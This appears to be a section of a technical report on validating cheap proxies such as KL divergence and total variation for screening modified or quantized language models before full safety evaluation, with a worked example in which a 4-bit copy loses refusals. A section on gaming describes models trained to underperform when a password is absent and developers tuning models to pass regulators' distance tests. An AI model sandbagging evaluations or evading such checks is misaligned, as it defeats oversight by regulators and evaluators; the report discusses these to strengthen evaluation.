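Leaving out single copies is often too easy a test. If a study includes the 6-bit and 4-bit copies of a Llama model, predicting the result for the 5-bit copy only requires interpolating between them. A developer usually needs a prediction for a model or method that the study didn't include. The researchers should therefore leave out every Llama copy, set the threshold using the other families, and test it on Llama. They can then repeat this for each model family and each method of alteration.

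Felicio left out each family of alteration methods in turn, and each still lay close to the shared KL curve. But individual families were far from the curve on Python code, so the test has to hold out kinds of text too.

Felicio also warns against counting every copy as separate evidence. Copies of one model share its characteristics, so the study treats its 54 combinations of model and text as the independent units, not its 802 copies. A dozen copies that range from nearly intact to badly damaged will give a near-perfect fit for almost any measure that rises with damage.

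### Counting missed changes

A proxy can correlate highly with the true change and still miss serious cases. Suppose 100 copies of a model have true changes spread evenly between 0 and 10, and a proxy predicts 98 of them exactly. The other two have changed by 8, but the proxy gives 0 for both. The correlation is still about 0.93. If those two copies have stopped refusing dangerous requests, a safety evaluator who relies on the proxy will miss them.

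A validation study should therefore also report the miss rate, the share of truly changed copies that the proxy clears. If the true miss rate is $m$, the chance of seeing no misses among $n$ changed copies is $(1-m)^n$. The highest miss rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$m_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 20 copies this is 14%. A proxy that caught all 20 could still miss one changed copy in seven.

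| Truly changed copies, none missed | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

One miss among 20 changed models raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 14% to 22%. Adding unchanged copies doesn't lower this limit, because they contain no change for the proxy to miss.

The formula also assumes that the copies are independent. If the 20 copies are five versions each of four models, and the proxy either works for all versions of a model or for none, the study has only four independent cases and the limit is 53%.

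Choi and colleagues use the same kind of limit for repeated training runs, aiming to approve only recipes that fail in at most one run in ten. When they approved recipes by average score, nearly half of the approved recipes exceeded that rate in runs they had set aside. When they required the upper limit on the failure rate to be below 10%, that share fell to 0.6%. The stricter rule also withholds approval from some good recipes. One failed in 3 of 59 runs, or 5%, but wasn't approved because its upper limit at 90% confidence was 11%.

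The study should report false alarms too, since a proxy that flags every copy misses no changed copies. Suppose 100 of 1,000 copies have changed, and a proxy misses 14 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 unchanged copies. The developer then runs the full evaluation on the 176 flagged copies instead of all 1,000. Of the 824 copies that the proxy cleared, 14 (1.7%) have changed.

### Small changes and predictions made in advance

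Most real decisions concern copies that are nearly as good as the original, so the proxy has to work there. Nikolić and colleagues, whose overall correlations came mostly from damaged models, also checked how quickly the correlation returns as worse copies enter the comparison:

| Largest loss of score allowed | Qwen3.6 copies | Correlation of KL with score | Devstral copies | Correlation of KL with score |
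|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 18 | −0.07 | 22 | −0.23 |
| 1.5% | 18 | −0.07 | 23 | −0.30 |
| 2.0% | 20 | −0.25 | 25 | −0.41 |
| 2.5% | 24 | −0.55 | 26 | −0.47 |

Adding six slightly worse copies of Qwen3.6 turned no correlation into a moderate one. The choice of copies can therefore make a proxy look useful or useless. If a developer will accept a loss of 1%, the study needs many copies that have lost between 0 and 2%, and it should report misses and false alarms for those copies separately. Researchers can make such copies themselves, for example by rounding different layers to different precisions.

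Because such choices affect the result, the researchers should write down which copies they will test, what counts as a real change, where the threshold lies and how many misses they will tolerate before they measure anything. The range they accept also has to be narrow enough to be useful. A developer who needs predictions within 10% would learn little from a range as wide as the one Felicio registered for the ratio of token flips to total variation.

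Choi and colleagues add a rule for researchers who want more data after a disappointing result. Each attempt risks a wrong approval, and these risks add up. Five attempts at 5% each could bring the total risk to 25%, so someone who plans five attempts should allow only 1% for each.

### Choosing the threshold

Validation shows how often copies with a given proxy value have really changed. It can't show how many misses are acceptable, because that depends on what each kind of error costs. Suppose a full evaluation costs $E$ and would catch any harmful change, while a missed change costs $M$. If a copy has a probability $p$ of harmful change, skipping the evaluation costs $pM$ on average. The evaluation is worth its price when

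$$p > \frac{E}{M}$$

Here is an invented result from a validation study:

| Total variation | Copies with a harmful change |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5% |
| 0.02 | 2% |
| 0.05 | 10% |
| 0.10 | 30% |
| 0.20 | 80% |

Three people with different costs would read it differently:

| Who decides | Cost of acting needlessly | Cost of a missed change | Acts when $p$ exceeds | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
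| Engineer | \$8,000 for a full evaluation | \$80,000 in repairs and lost customers | 10% | 0.05 |
| Safety evaluator | \$20,000 for a full evaluation with red-teaming | \$20 million in harm | 0.1% | None, so every copy gets the evaluation |
| Regulator | \$300,000 in legal duties for the developer | \$1 million in harm | 30% | 0.10 |

In practice, an engineer, a safety evaluator and a regulator would disagree about which changes are harmful, and none of them would be mistaken. The engineer cares about changed answers, the safety evaluator about refusals and the regulator about broad capability, so each needs to validate the proxy separately.

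Pacchiardi and colleagues leave the regulators' threshold to policymakers, but add that choosing it may require data on how many altered models would count as new at each possible value. An enforcement office would face very different demands if 50 models a year counted as new than if 50,000 did.

The person who sets the threshold is often not the one harmed by the changes it misses. Choi and colleagues therefore want the documentation to name who chose each threshold and who accepted it for a given deployment. A hospital using an outside model could then see that the supplier's threshold suited a shopping assistant, and ask for a stricter one.

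### Drift through many small alterations

A model can change a great deal without crossing a threshold if the developer compares each version only with the one before. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article on the OECD's AI website, argues that incremental updates can alter a model substantially while attracting little notice. Its hypothetical example is a mental-health assistant that begins to echo patients' wishes after a routine update to the underlying model.

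How badly the steps understate the total depends on the measure. Take the sentence "The meeting is on", for which the original model gave Monday a probability of 0.6 and Friday 0.1. Suppose ten updates each move one percentage point from Monday to Friday:

| | Largest single step | Sum of ten steps | Original against final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.0006 | 0.004 | 0.040 |

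For total variation and the L1 distance between profiles, adding up the steps gives an upper limit on the total change. This isn't true of KL, because it grows with the square of a small change. Ten equal steps in one direction produce roughly a hundred times the KL of one step, but the sum of their separate KLs is only ten times as large. In this example, every step is far below 0.01 nats, the level below which Helcig and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy, and so is the sum, but the final model's KL from the original is four times that level.

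As with capability profiles, the remedy is to compare every version with the same fixed original, which requires keeping the original's weights, its answers and the exact test software. Providers of hosted models sometimes retire old versions, so a customer who can't keep the weights should at least save the original's replies to a large set of prompts.

Once a version has gone through the full evaluation, its own results are the best guide to its safety, so later versions can use it as their reference instead of the first model. The developer should still record the distance from the first model, because a regulator may ask when the product became a new one.

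Models that keep learning while in use make this harder. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that current practice assumes developers freeze a model's weights before they evaluate it. If the weights keep changing, there are no separate versions to compare. A developer could test a weekly snapshot against the original, but a user could encounter a harmful change days before the next test.

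### Gaming once a proxy decides legal duties

A validated proxy works for the kinds of modified copies in the study. If a low value exempts developers from legal duties, some will design copies to get one, and the relation the study found between the proxy and behaviour change may not hold for those copies.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) examines how companies might follow the letter of the EU's AI Act while defeating its purpose. It cites estimates that compliance can cost as much as €400,000, and fines for breaking the Act can reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue, so a company has reasons both to avoid the duties and to do so legally. The paper gives the example of Chrysler, which imported a 2001 car with rear seats to get the lower tax on passenger cars, then removed the seats so that the car counted as a light truck under environmental rules.

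Several of the strategies they describe would work against measures of change:

- A developer could choose benchmarks on which the model doesn't look too capable, or by the same logic ones on which a modified copy looks unchanged.
- A developer could train the model to do badly on purpose when it takes a test. Yew and colleagues cite an experiment in which a password in the prompt controlled how well GPT-4 and Claude did on a benchmark. They compare this to the software that Volkswagen used to reduce emissions during official tests.
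- A company could steer a model with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, and argue that it hasn't made a substantial modification, even if the effect is the same.
- A developer could distil a large model into a smaller one that stays below a compute limit, or spread training over many devices so that the total is hard to measure.

*Beyond Training* (2026) lists other ways to reach frontier capability while staying below a compute threshold, such as reusing parts of existing models or using more compute when the model answers. Most of this discussion is about the Act's limit of 10²⁵ operations for systemic risk, but the one-third rule for modifiers also counts only training compute.

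Yew and colleagues acknowledge that these are mostly predictions. The Act is new, there was little documented evidence of such behaviour when they wrote, and courts may rule out some of the strategies.

Developers can game output distances too. If regulators published the texts on which they measure distance, a developer could apply a KL penalty to exactly those texts during training and let the model change everywhere else. Keeping the texts secret and replacing them regularly would make this harder, as would using several proxies that react to different things. Yew and colleagues suggest that independent third parties carry out risk assessments. Random audits would also help. If a regulator fully evaluated a random 5% of the models that pass, a developer who gamed 20 models would have a 64% chance of being audited at least once. Researchers can also check for the problem in advance by testing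 the proxy on copies of the model deliberately trained to pass it.

### A worked procedure for one modified model

Suppose the company with the chat service has a new 4-bit copy of its 16-bit model and wants to know whether it needs the full evaluation suite. It should first check whether a proxy is suitable at all. Some alterations should go directly to the full suite:

- unlearning of hazardous knowledge, which also needs relearning tests and tests after rounding
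- fine-tuning of a chat model for the public, until someone has validated a proxy for that method, because narrow training can change conduct far from the training data
- rounding to 2 or 3 bits and deletion of whole layers, where damage is so likely that a screen saves little
- any method or model family that the validation study didn't cover
- copies from a third party that hasn't disclosed how it made them

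Four-bit rounding isn't on this list, so the company can start with proxies. The numbers below, including the limits, are illustrative. In an earlier study, the company made one damaged copy of each of 29 models, counting a copy as damaged if it lost more than 1.5 points of accuracy. A total variation limit of 0.05 flagged all 29 copies, so the miss rate for this kind of damage is probably below 10%. The company can't tell from this study whether the limit would catch changes in refusals.

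**Measure the noise floor.** The company runs the 16-bit model twice, with the batch sizes and software that will differ in the real comparison.

To screen by total variation, the company runs both models on the same four kinds of text under teacher forcing. It looks at each kind separately, because an average could hide a problem in one of them. It also reads the replies to the 50 prompts with the largest distances.

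**Counting answer flips.** The original model and its modified copy answer the same 5,000 benchmark questions. The copy gets 120 questions right that the original got wrong, and gets 145 wrong that the original got right, so 265 answers (5.3%) flip. Accuracy falls by 0.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 1.1-point loss to a 0.1-point gain.

In the propensity test, both models respond to 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones that sound risky. A grader marks whether each reply is a refusal, and a person checks every request where the two models' marks differ.

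| Check | Original against itself | Original against copy | Limit, set in advance | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, user chats | 0.004 | 0.031 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Total variation, maths | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Total variation, code | 0.003 | 0.022 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Total variation, Portuguese | 0.005 | 0.044 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Answer flips | 0.9% | 5.3% | 8% | Yes |
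| Loss of accuracy, worst plausible value | 0.3 points | 1.1 points | 1.5 points | Yes |
| Loss of refusals on harmful requests, worst plausible value | 1.0 point | 5.7 points | 3 points | No |
| Change in refusals on harmless requests, worst plausible value | 0.9 points | 1.8 points | 3 points | Yes |

The "worst plausible value" is the unfavourable end of the 95% confidence interval. Using it prevents a copy from passing just because the test had too few prompts to find a significant change. The limit also has to be achievable for a copy with no real shift. With 500 prompts and 6% of verdicts changing, the interval extends about 2 points either way, so such a copy would usually stay within the 3-point limit.

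The copy goes to the full suite if any single value exceeds its limit, and here the drop in refusals does. The copy stopped refusing 24 harmful requests and began refusing 6 others, a net loss of 18 refusals out of 500 requests, or 3.6 percentage points. Neither total variation nor answer flips showed this drop.

If every check had stayed within its limit, the company could still have searched for changes that nobody had thought to test. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an AI agent that questions two models, proposes differences between them and checks whether those differences also appear on new prompts. Sometimes the agent is given the same model twice, to test whether it reports differences that don't exist. A confirmed difference in safety-relevant behaviour would be another reason to run the full suite.

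Before paying for the suite, the company should read the 24 replies in which the copy stopped refusing. If those replies give real help with dangerous tasks, the company can reject the copy immediately and try a different rounding method.
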